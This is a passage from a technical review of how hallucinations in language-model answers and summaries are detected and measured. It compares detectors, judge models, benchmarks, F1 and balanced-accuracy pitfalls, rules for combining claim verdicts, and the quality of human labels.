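4. In further training, the small model earned rewards for a correct verdict, for the right format, and for an explanation that led an untrained copy of Llama to the correct verdict.

On 12 datasets, FaithLens had an average macro-F1 of 86.4, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for MiniCheck. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting hallucinated claims and one for spotting supported ones. The lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, but FaithLens is much cheaper. Checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens, $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and $140.60 with OpenAI's o1. At those prices, checking a twelve-claim summary costs a tenth of a cent with FaithLens and about 15 cents with GPT-5.2.

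FaithLens gives only two verdicts, so it doesn't separate conflicts from baseless information. It is slower than checkers of the same size that output only a label, because it writes out its reasoning first. Si and colleagues rated its explanations only where the verdict was correct, so their ratings don't show how convincing the explanations are when the verdict is wrong. A convincing explanation of a wrong verdict could be worse for a reader than no explanation.

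Si and colleagues also tested whether checkers benefit from the splitting and rewriting described earlier. When GPT-4.1 split the claims into smaller facts, FaithLens's score rose from 86.4 to 86.6. Rewriting the claims to stand alone made no difference. However, many of the claims in these datasets were already single sentences or smaller, so the test is weak evidence about whole summaries.

### Language models as judges

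A general-purpose language model needs no special training to act as a judge. The user gives it the source, the output and instructions, and it returns a verdict. Each check costs more than one by a small trained checker, and the results vary with the model and the prompt.

Judges differ most in how readily they flag an error. Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, gave several models the same prompt and the test outputs from Niu and colleagues' collection. On average across the three tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 95 percent of the faulty outputs, but only 48 percent of its flags were correct. Llama 3.3 70B caught 55 percent, and 78 percent of its flags were correct. Gemini would suit someone who must not miss an error and has time to check its flags.

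Vukovic and colleagues reduced the false alarms by making the judge model use a database. The model records the facts in the source as database entries, writes queries to look up what the output claims, and uses the results to reconsider its initial verdict. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, precision rose from 48 to 62 percent and recall fell from 95 to 89 percent.

The method takes five prompts instead of one, and the model reads about 4,500 to 9,700 tokens per output instead of 800 to 1,800. The researchers also examined the databases for 150 sources and found that 22 left something out, but only 8 of those led to a wrong verdict, because the judge could still consult the original text.

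### Judging with human-labelled examples

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, a judge whose prompt contains the source, the output to be judged, and other models' outputs for the same source in which people have marked the errors. The paper tests this approach on FaithBench, which has ten summaries of each article. To judge one summary, FaithJudge received the other nine with their marked spans, their labels and references to the relevant parts of the article.

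With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached 84 percent balanced accuracy on FaithBench's clear cases when it was given other summaries of the same article with their errors marked. Without these examples, no detector in the same study exceeded 69 percent. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. Adding the examples mainly helped it catch more errors, though it also raised slightly more false alarms. The examples probably help because different models make mistakes on the same parts of an article, so an error marked in one summary shows the judge what to check in another.

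The method only works if people have already labelled several outputs for the same source. This suits a leaderboard, which gives every new model the same articles, but it is no use to someone with a single summary of a new document.

The FaithJudge leaderboard also provides a more recent comparison of the two tasks than Niu and colleagues' human labels. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* lists results for 12 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on 150 articles and 139 questions from that collection. FaithJudge flagged about 10 percent of the summaries and 6 percent of the answers. Eleven models had a higher rate for summaries, and Mistral Small's rates were nearly equal. In Niu and colleagues' results, though, four of the six older models did worse on answers.

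This suggests that newer models have improved more at answering than at summarising, but the evidence has limits. At least one of the six older models had hallucinated on each source, so the rates don't apply to ordinary material. FaithJudge also counts invalid responses, such as a failed attempt at a summary, as hallucinations. The published results don't include output lengths, so longer summaries could account for some of the gap.

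### Detectors that use the writing model's own signals

Some detectors look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the output. SelfCheckGPT has that model produce several more outputs and flags statements in the original that the new outputs don't support. Other methods use the probabilities the model gave its words, or use its internal activity. Chuang and colleagues, for example, used its attention.

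Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed to generate text, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look consistent. Methods that use a model's internal activity require access to the model itself, which users of commercial services usually don't have.

*OpenHalDet* tested 16 methods of this kind on outputs from four models. It grouped the methods by how much access they need and reported the AUC, where guessing scores 50. The group averages ranged from 62 to 70 on question answering and from 54 to 61 on summaries. Every group scored lower on summaries than on question answering for all four models.

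The gap is consistent, but its cause is unclear. The question-answering average covers eight datasets, some of them multiple-choice or closed-book, while all the summaries come from XSum. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels used to score the detectors. If it made more mistakes on summaries, those mistakes would have pulled the summary scores towards 50.

### Why F1 scores can mislead

Most comparisons of detection on the two tasks use F1, which depends on how common errors are as well as on how good the detector is. Let *h* be the share of outputs that are hallucinated, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, which is the share of faithful outputs that it wrongly flags. Then:

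precision = *rh* ÷ (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of hallucinated outputs and wrongly flags 10 percent of faithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 outputs are hallucinated, the detector flags 240 of them and 70 faithful ones, so its precision is 77 percent and its F1 is 79. If only 50 are hallucinated, it flags 40 of them and 95 faithful ones, so its precision falls to 30 percent and its F1 to 43.

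The detector is equally good in both cases, with a balanced accuracy of 85 percent. An F1 of 79 on one task and 43 on another therefore doesn't prove that the second task is harder, because the second may just have fewer errors to find.

### Detecting faulty answers and summaries

Niu and colleagues' collection again allows the closest comparison, with 900 answers and 900 summaries in its test set. The table combines their results with later ones reported by Vukovic and colleagues. The first five detectors are prompted judges, and the last three were trained on examples from the collection.

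| Detector | Recall, answers | Recall, summaries | F1, answers | F1, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84.4% | 89.2% | 30.8 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 90.6% | 97.6% | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.5% | 93.1% | 45.9 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fact by fact | 92.5% | 88.2% | 50.8 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a database | 92.5% | 84.3% | 58.5 | 66.9 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained | 76.3% | 54.9% | 68.2 | 59.1 |
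| LettuceDetect, trained | 75.0% | 55.9% | 70.2 | 59.7 |
| RAG-HAT, trained | 73.1% | 59.8% | 74.8 | 67.6 |

As published, the prompted judges all have a higher F1 on summaries than on answers, while the reverse is true of all the trained detectors. However, GPT-4-turbo's published F1 of 45.6 on answers appears to be wrong. Its published precision and recall give 48.6, which would be slightly higher than its F1 on summaries.

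The prompted judges' advantage on summaries may come from the mix of faulty and sound outputs in the test set. Answers and summaries contain hallucinations about equally often in the whole collection, but Niu and colleagues don't give the rates for the test set. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, measured the share of hallucinated characters. In the answers, it was 8.6 percent in their training portion and 5.4 percent in the test set. In the summaries, it was about 3 percent in both. So the test answers are probably faulty less often than the test summaries, which would lower every detector's precision, and hence its F1, on answers.

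All three trained detectors had nearly the same precision on both tasks, but their recall was 13 to 21 points lower on summaries, meaning they missed a larger share of the faulty ones. The share of outputs that are faulty can't explain this gap, because recall depends only on the faulty outputs. The training data may be part of the reason, because the share of text that is hallucinated is nearly three times as high in its answers as in its summaries. This gives the detectors much more training on the kinds of error that answers contain. Nobody has tested this explanation by training a detector on equal amounts of hallucinated text from both tasks.

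*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* avoids the problem with F1 by also reporting balanced accuracy on outputs from this collection. With a plain prompt, o3-mini scored 81.6 percent on answers and 80.3 percent on summaries. With FaithJudge's examples, it scored 85.4 and 84.9 percent. With the same examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher on answers than on summaries, while Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly higher on summaries. A majority vote of the three judges scored 83.8 percent on answers and 88.0 percent on summaries.

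For a capable judge, then, the two tasks are about equally hard when the outputs are similar in length and the source is short. These articles average well under 1,000 words, so the result doesn't apply to summaries of books.

### Finding the exact words

A flag on a whole summary leaves the reader to find the error, so some detectors mark the specific words that are wrong. Researchers score these detectors by how closely the characters they mark overlap with those marked by people.

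Yamada and Arase tested a new method that hides each word of the output in turn and tries to predict it from the source. If no part of the source makes the word predictable, the method marks it as hallucinated. Otherwise it shows the matching place in the source to help the reader check. Yamada and Arase compared the method with a trained Llama 3.1 8B and with LettuceDetect, a small model that labels every word.

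The next table combines their results with two from Niu and colleagues. The balanced accuracies are estimates calculated from each detector's precision, its recall, and the share of hallucinated characters in the test set.

| Detector | F1, answers | F1, summaries | Balanced accuracy, answers | Balanced accuracy, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 32.6 | 24.1 | 71% | 77% |
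| Llama-2-13B, trained | 58.2 | 38.8 | 79% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 39.8 | 47.6 | 67% | 69% |
| LettuceDetect, trained | 64.4 | 44.6 | 80% | 67% |
| Word prediction, trained | 54.8 | 40.3 | 88% | 68% |

GPT-4-turbo's F1 is lower on summaries than on answers only because summaries contain less hallucinated text, not because they are harder to check. It found 65 percent of the hallucinated characters in summaries and 52 percent in answers, with a similar false-alarm rate. If 5.4 percent of the characters in summaries had been hallucinated, as in the answers, its F1 on summaries would have been about 36.

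Three of the four trained detectors found a smaller share of the hallucinated characters in summaries than in answers. Llama-2-13B found 61 percent in answers and 31 percent in summaries. For the word-prediction method, the figures were 83 and 38 percent. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, found a slightly larger share in summaries, although its training was very similar to Llama-2-13B's.

The type of error also affects how hard it is to detect. One of the researchers checked 700 words by hand and found that the word-prediction method had misjudged 12 of the 71 words that added baseless information and 32 of the 41 that conflicted with the source. Conflicting statements often reuse the source's subject matter, so their words may look predictable even when the statement is wrong, as when "could" is changed to "will".

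### Results from separate datasets

Four of the 12 datasets that Si and colleagues used contain claims from answers, and four contain claims from summaries. The table gives the average macro-F1 for each group.

| Detector | Answer datasets | Summary datasets |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 88.4 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| MiniCheck | 83.6 | 73.7 |
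| AlignScore | 81.3 | 66.5 |

Four of these five detectors did worse on summaries than on answers, and the older small checkers had the largest gaps. But the datasets differ in more than the task. One answer dataset consists of single facts that its creators had already rewritten to stand alone, while two of the summary datasets contain news summaries by older systems. Some of the gap may therefore come from the unit being judged. Scores also vary within each group. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 87.9 on summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles and 72.7 on summaries from XSum.

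### Benchmarks with planted errors

Natural errors are expensive to label, so some benchmarks plant errors in correct text, as *LongNovel* did for about half of its faulty summaries. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built the best known of these benchmarks, *HaluEval*, by having ChatGPT write a false counterpart for each of 10,000 correct answers and 10,000 correct news summaries. ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each output and picked the more plausible one. For a question about which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky, the right answer is Highway 60 and the false one is Highway 70.

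Each model received either the correct or the false version of an answer or summary and had to label whether it contained a hallucination. ChatGPT labelled 62.59 percent of the answers and 58.53 percent of the summaries correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent. Claude 2 labelled 69.8 percent of the answers and 57.8 percent of the summaries correctly. All five models that clearly beat guessing on answers did worse on summaries.

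These models are long out of date, and the two tests gave them different information. They had the article when they judged a summary, but they appear to have judged answers from memory, without the background passage, since Li and colleagues report separately that supplying such knowledge improved detection.

In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. They took correct answers to factual questions and human-written summaries of conversations, and had a language model insert one error in each. Google Translate produced the non-English versions, and native speakers checked the translations and the errors.

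Fourteen models then had to name the type of each error. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in English.

| Type of error | What changes | Answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | A person, place or other name | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| Relation | How things are connected, such as their order or cause | 86.7% | 79.0% |
| Sentence | The text gains an invented statement | 74.4% | 67.6% |

Every model did worse on summaries than on question answering in every language, by about 7 to 11 points overall. Abdaljalil and colleagues explain that an error in an answer usually affects one identifiable name or relation, while an error in a summary is spread through a longer text. In the English results, the gap differs little between the three types of error, and in every model it is at least as wide for relations as for invented statements, although they write that it is widest for invented statements.

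The task is quite unlike checking a summary. The models were given the correct text next to the altered one, without the conversation itself, and only had to classify an error that was known to be there. The results show that changes are harder to classify in summaries, but they do not show that changes are harder to detect against a source. Abdaljalil and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4o, which ranked first, had inserted the errors.

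### Removing the source

By contrast, the trained detector from Chundru and Biswas did almost equally well on both tasks in HaluEval, with an F1 of 0.97 on answers and 0.96 on summaries. These scores can be compared because the benchmark has as many faithful outputs as hallucinated ones.

Chundru and Biswas then removed the source from every test item and reran the same detector. It now had only the question and the answer when it checked an answer.

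| Task | F1 with the source | F1 without the source | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1% |
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 | 24% |

On a balanced set, flagging every summary gives an F1 of 0.67, and the detector's F1 without the article was not far above that. On answers, it did almost as well without the source as with it.

That should be impossible if the test measures whether an answer agrees with its source. Another HaluEval question asks which political party the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 belonged to. The right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party". Both are plausible, so a reader needs either the passage or knowledge of the facts to tell which is correct.

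Chundru and Biswas suggest that false answers often contain implausible names or numbers, which a detector can identify from the question alone. The detector might also pick up on differences in how the answers were made. The right answers came from an existing dataset, while ChatGPT wrote the false ones and was allowed to make them about five words longer. For example, "Labour Party" is one word longer than "Conservative". A detector could learn that longer, more complete phrases tend to be false, a kind of cue researchers call a shortcut, without learning to check answers against the source.

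The experiment doesn't show which shortcut the detector used. It may also somewhat exaggerate the drop for summaries, because the detector was trained with sources and might have scored higher if trained without them. But that can't explain why its score on answers barely changed.

The detector did badly on other material, as one would expect if it had learned shortcuts. Chundru and Biswas ran it on SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with evidence from research abstracts. It labelled nearly all the claims hallucinated and was correct about 35 percent of the time. They attribute this to the technical vocabulary and cautious wording of scientific claims. A model already trained on biomedical text, then trained on only 484 examples from SciFact, was correct 76 percent of the time.

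Anyone choosing a detector can repeat the test by rerunning the benchmark with the source hidden. If the score barely changes, the original score is not evidence that the detector can compare an answer with its source.

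## Turning many verdicts into one

A short-form answer contains one claim, so the verdict on that claim is the verdict on the answer. The Norbridge summary produced eight verdicts, and a longer summary can produce dozens. The rule for combining them affects the published hallucination rate and how much the checker's mistakes matter. People who label summaries don't always seem to follow the rule that benchmarks assume, which makes detectors' scores harder to interpret.

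### Three rules

Suppose a summary has *n* claims, of which *e* are hallucinated.

- Under the strict rule, the summary is unfaithful if *e* is 1 or more.
- The average is *e* ÷ *n*, the share of claims that are wrong. Some researchers report the share that are right instead.
- The error count is *e* itself.

The strict rule suits someone who will use a summary without checking it again, because one wrong dose in a medical summary can do harm even if the rest is accurate. The average suits a comparison of models over many outputs, because it doesn't rise simply when a model writes more. The count suits an editor who plans to correct every error and wants to know how much work that will take.

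The strict rule also gives a summary of twenty claims the same verdict whether one claim is wrong or all twenty are. With averaging, a model can lower its error rate by adding safe, obvious claims without removing any errors. The faithfulness scores that Wan and colleagues reported are averages over sentences, so one wholly invented sentence in a summary of ten would lower the score by only about 10 points out of 100.

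A plain count of errors gives a trivial slip the same weight as a reversed finding. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which compares AI-written versions of research papers with the originals, therefore counts major contradictions, such as a fabricated result, separately from minor ones, such as an overly strong generalisation.

Different rules can give different figures for how much a model has improved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* compares that model with GPT-5.2 on prompts where users had reported factual errors. It reports that GPT-5.4's claims were 33 percent less likely to be false, but its responses were only 18 percent less likely to contain an error. Both figures can be right, because a response that goes from three errors to two still contains an error. If 10 percent of claims are wrong and each response makes 20 independent claims, cutting the errors by a third lowers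 the share of faulty responses from 88 to 75 percent, a relative drop of only 15 percent.

Claim-level and response-level error rates can also rank models differently. In a 2025 OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, o3 has a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7 against 12.9 percent) but a higher share of responses with a major incorrect claim (22.0 against 20.6 percent). The differences are small, and o3 made more claims per response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on two models released in August, gives both the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one. These OpenAI figures measure factuality, but the same arithmetic applies to faithfulness.

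### How a checker's mistakes add up

A checker's errors accumulate over a long summary, just as the writer's do. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5 percent of sound claims. It will then flag 5 percent of sound one-claim answers. If its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one claim in about 64 percent of sound twenty-claim summaries (1 − 0.95²⁰), and so fail them under the strict rule. To fail only 5 percent of sound summaries of that length, it could wrongly flag no more than about one sound claim in 390.

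Missed errors need a different sum. If a checker misses a share *m* of hallucinated claims and a summary contains *k* of them, then:

chance of missing all of them = *m*ᵏ

chance of missing at least one = 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ

*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) gives realistic values for *m*. It tested seven models on claims about court decisions. One model, GLM-4.7, accepted 1.18 percent of the claims that a decision contradicted and 9.55 percent of those absent from it. If a summary contained three claims absent from its source, this model would miss all three less than once in 1,000 times, so the strict verdict would almost always be right. But it would miss at least one of them 26 percent of the time, so an editor who corrected only the flagged claims would often leave an error behind.

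Summaries with a single error are the hardest to catch under the strict rule, because the checker has only one chance to find an error. Such summaries were common among the faulty ones that Llama-2-7B generated in Niu and colleagues' study, and they may be common more generally.

Many detectors give each claim a score and flag those below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also flags more sound claims. The table shows a hypothetical detector at two settings, again assuming that its mistakes are independent.

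| Outcome | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims caught | 60% | 90% |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged | 1% | 5% |
| Sound one-claim answers failed | 1% | 5% |
| Sound twenty-claim summaries failed | 18% | 64% |
| Summaries with three errors in which it catches all three | 22% | 73% |

The high threshold does little harm on short answers but makes the strict rule nearly useless on long summaries. A reader who can check each flag might still prefer the high threshold, since a sound twenty-claim summary would produce only one false alarm on average. A program that rejects summaries automatically needs a lower threshold.

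False alarms can also make a detector look better than it is. At the high threshold, the detector catches 90 percent of errors but would reject about 96 percent of twenty-claim summaries that contain one error. In the additional 6 percent of summaries, it would miss the error and flag a sound claim instead. A benchmark that records only the verdict on the whole summary would count these as successes.

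A second check can remove some false alarms, but it may also dismiss some real errors. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* uses one model to sort the claims and a second system, with access to the original paper's files, to re-examine those labelled contradictory. If a second check upheld only a fifth of the false alarms at the high threshold, sound summaries would fail 18 percent of the time instead of 64.

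In practice, a checker's mistakes can cluster, as a writer's can, so the false alarms are concentrated in fewer summaries. But their accumulation is still a problem, and *LongNovel* uses it to explain why one detector fell to the level of guessing when it judged many small pieces.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

A judge's mistakes can substantially distort a hallucination rate. *Factored Verification* (2023) used a model to check summaries of academic papers and reported at least one hallucination in most summaries from each of four models. The researchers then inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts. They agreed with all of its "supported" verdicts but only 66 percent of its "unsupported" ones. Their best guess was that the true rate was two thirds of the reported one.

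That correction works for claims but not for whole summaries. If a third of flags are wrong, independently of each other, a summary with two flagged claims still has an 89 percent chance of containing an error.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a more general correction. Let *h* be the true share of hallucinated outputs, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate. The judge will flag a share *p* of the outputs:

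*p* = *rh* + *f*(1 − *h*)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

*h* = (*p* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of faulty summaries, wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones, and flags 17 percent of a model's summaries overall. The model's true rate of faulty summaries is then (17 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10), or 10 percent. For a better model with a true rate of 3 percent, the same judge would flag about 12 percent, four times the true rate. This judge overstates any true rate below a third and understates any rate above it. The overstatement is largest for the best models, and the gaps between models shrink.

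The correction requires human labels for some of the outputs to estimate *r* and *f*. In one example from Lee and colleagues, narrowing the corrected rate to a range of 10 percentage points takes about 200 labels, however many outputs the judge has scored.

It also fails when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the result becomes unstable as *r* − *f* approaches zero. The best detector that Bao and colleagues tested on disputed summaries had a balanced accuracy of 62.3 percent, so *r* − *f* was about 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 multiplies any error in the numerator by four.

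Comparing two models is harder still, because a judge may be better at spotting one model's mistakes than the other's. On biology questions, Fiedler found that *r* − *f* for a single judge was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. Applying one model's correction to both can reverse their ranking, and the confidence interval can make the wrong ranking look certain. Researchers therefore need human labels for each model they compare.

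### Whether people follow the strict rule

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth. Most faithfulness benchmarks have one label per summary and assume the strict rule that a "faithful" label means every sentence is supported. Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested that assumption in *Averaging Bias*, the August 2026 study that found unsupported claims inside sentences that annotators had passed. They hypothesise that people often accept a summary when most of its sentences are faithful. Checking every sentence is tiring, so annotators may fall back on an overall impression.

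Detectors that judge a whole output at once can have the same weakness, as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns.

The test in *Averaging Bias* has four steps:

1. Five open models (three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B) judge each sentence of a summary separately, giving 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful.
2. A program combines the scores in two ways. The minimum follows the strict rule, and the mean gives partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one error has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67.
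3. The researchers calculate how closely each result correlates with the human labels, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.
4. If the mean matches the labels at least as well as the minimum does, they conclude that the annotators did not follow the strict rule.

With perfect judges and strict annotators, the minimum would match the labels exactly and the mean would not. Real judges make mistakes, and these affect the minimum more, because a single false alarm turns it from 1 to 0. The minimum therefore matches the labels better than the mean only if the judges' error rate per sentence is low enough. Zhang, Feng and Zhou calculated the limit as 17.5 percent for the AggreFact-CNN benchmark, 32.2 percent for AggreFact-Other, and 50 percent for the remaining two benchmarks. Their proof also assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions.

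They then looked for specific mislabelled summaries. They called a summary suspicious if it was labelled "faithful" but each of the five judges had flagged at least one of its sentences as unfaithful. For up to 25 suspicious summaries per benchmark, an annotator reread the sentences that all five had flagged. The table gives the results, with correlations for the most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B.

| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean fits better | Correlation of minimum and mean | "Faithful" items that are suspicious | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
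|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 0.39 and 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 0.19 and 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 0.40 and 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 0.39 and 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

One confirmed error was a summary that put the football club Barcelona six points ahead, when the article said they were six games from winning the title. Others were leftover web page text, such as an invitation to click for more news about Manchester United. Such text has no support in the article but would hardly mislead anyone.

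The evidence is partial on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, where the results for two of the five judges favoured the minimum. Zhang, Feng and Zhou reply that a small gap doesn't prove the labels are strict. In their simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the gap was only 0.03 even when 60 percent of the labels followed an averaging rule. That is a fair defence, but it also means we can't learn much about these two benchmarks from the test.

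The results that look strongest also have problems. HaluEval did not have annotators label its summaries individually. It assumed that the original news summaries were faithful, so the result reveals faults in those summaries, not a habit of human annotators.

AggreFact-Other has human labels, but it consists mostly of answers and other short texts, averaging about two sentences. In a sample of 61 of its sentences, 54 percent were fragments or otherwise too unclear to judge, which left only 28 for estimating the judges' error rates. When a judge flags a harmless fragment, the text's minimum score falls more than its mean, which could make it look as if the annotators had averaged across sentences.

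The condition on judge error is also less certain to hold than the paper's text suggests. The text says every confidence interval is below the limit, but the paper's table shows that several are not. On AggreFact-CNN, the estimated error rates are 12 to 16 percent, below the limit of 17.5 percent, but all five intervals extend to 22 percent or more. On AggreFact-Other, at least three of the five intervals cross the limit.

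A further experiment avoids some of these problems by using two datasets in which people had labelled each sentence. The researchers split each sentence into about five claims and repeated the test. The mean fitted the labels better for all five judges on both datasets. The researchers also reviewed 20 of the sentences that people had passed but all five judges had faulted, and confirmed an error in nine. In one, the source recorded only that "the ayes have it", while the summary reported unanimous support. When people label by sentence, each verdict covers less text, but they may still not check every claim.

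The manual samples are small, and the paper's own authors reviewed them. The method also can't distinguish an annotator who overlooks an error from one who notices it and accepts it. Either way, a "faithful" label doesn't guarantee that every sentence is supported.

### How human labels can reward a lenient detector

Researchers usually rank detectors by how often they agree with human labels. Suppose a benchmark has 100 summaries of ten sentences each. Forty have no errors, 30 have one faulty sentence, and 30 are mostly wrong. The annotators pass the first two groups and fail the third.

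A detector that finds every error and applies the strict rule fails 60 summaries, so it agrees with the annotators on only 70 of the 100. A lenient detector that passes any summary with at least eight error-free sentences agrees with them on all 100. The lenient detector therefore ranks first, even though it passes half of the summaries that contain errors.

This problem affects training as well as ranking. Zhang, Feng and Zhou point out that a detector trained on such labels may learn to ignore an isolated error. The problem matters much less for answers that make one claim, because there is only one verdict.

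### Reviewing disputed labels

If annotators overlook isolated errors, some of the mistakes counted against detectors in benchmarks are mistakes in the labels. Atasoy and colleagues investigated this by reviewing cases from two collections of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, in which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original label did not all agree.

Both collections have strict labels. In QAGS-C, three annotators judged each sentence, and a summary counts as consistent only if every sentence passed by majority vote. In SummEval, three experts rated each whole summary from 1 to 5, and it counts as consistent only if all three gave it a 5.

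Two people reviewed all 41 disputed summaries in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases (71 percent) in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 (87 percent) in SummEval. With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 88 to 96 percent and GPT-5 Mini's from 86 to 90 percent. The gains on SummEval were smaller. They are estimates because the researchers assumed that reviewing the other 142 cases would have given similar results.

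The reviewers agreed with the models far more often when the models reported an error. Across the two collections, they upheld 43 of 44 joint verdicts of "hallucinated" but only 27 of 40 joint verdicts of "consistent". That fits the idea that the original annotators had overlooked errors.

However, the reviewers saw the original label, each model's reason and the words it had marked. Only a model that reports an error can mark a phrase and explain what is wrong with it. The reasons may have helped the reviewers notice real errors, or persuaded them to accept doubtful ones. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations can influence such decisions.

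Other features of the study also favoured the models. The reviewers were two of its authors and worked from their own definitions of hallucination. When they could not agree, the case was decided by a vote among five labels, two of them from the models. Nobody reviewed the summaries on which both models agreed with the original label, so any error that all three missed stayed in the data. A stronger test would hide the models' verdicts from the reviewers and include a sample of undisputed summaries.

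### The Norbridge summary under each rule

The next table shows the three rules applied to the Norbridge summary, using the careful split into eight claims. It also includes the correct answer to the question about the vote and a wrong one.

| Rule | Answer: "17 March" | Answer: "3 March" | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Faithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| Average (share of claims wrong) | 0 of 1 (0%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
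| Error count | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The three rules always lead to the same verdict on a one-claim answer, but they give quite different impressions of the summary. The wrong answer looks much worse than the summary by the average, even though the summary contains three times as many errors.

The summary also has one addition, the town's population, which the table leaves out. Counting it as an error would raise the average to 50 percent and the count to four. The average also depends on how the checker divides the text. It is 75 percent by sentence, since three of the four sentences contain an error, and 14 percent with the careless split. The strict verdict is "unfaithful" in every case, so it depends least on the division.

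### What a published rate should state

A reader needs the following details to interpret a hallucination rate:

- **The task.** This includes the prompt, whether the model had a source, and how long the sources and outputs were.
- **The choice of test material.** OpenAI's August 2026 report, for example, explains that its prompts were deliberately difficult and that the rates don't represent ordinary use.
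- **The definition of an error.** Readers need to know how the checkers treated true additions, likely inferences and minor faults.
- **The unit and the rule.** A rate per claim should come with the splitting method and the average number of claims per output. It is best to give the response-level rate as well.
- **Refusals.** The report should give their number and say whether the rate includes them.
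- **The judge.** For human judges, this means how many people read each output, how often they agreed, and whether they labelled claims or whole outputs. For a detector, it means the threshold, the recall and the false-alarm rate, measured against human labels separately for each model.
- **The uncertainty.** The confidence interval should reflect the number of outputs and, if a detector judged them, the number of human labels behind any correction.
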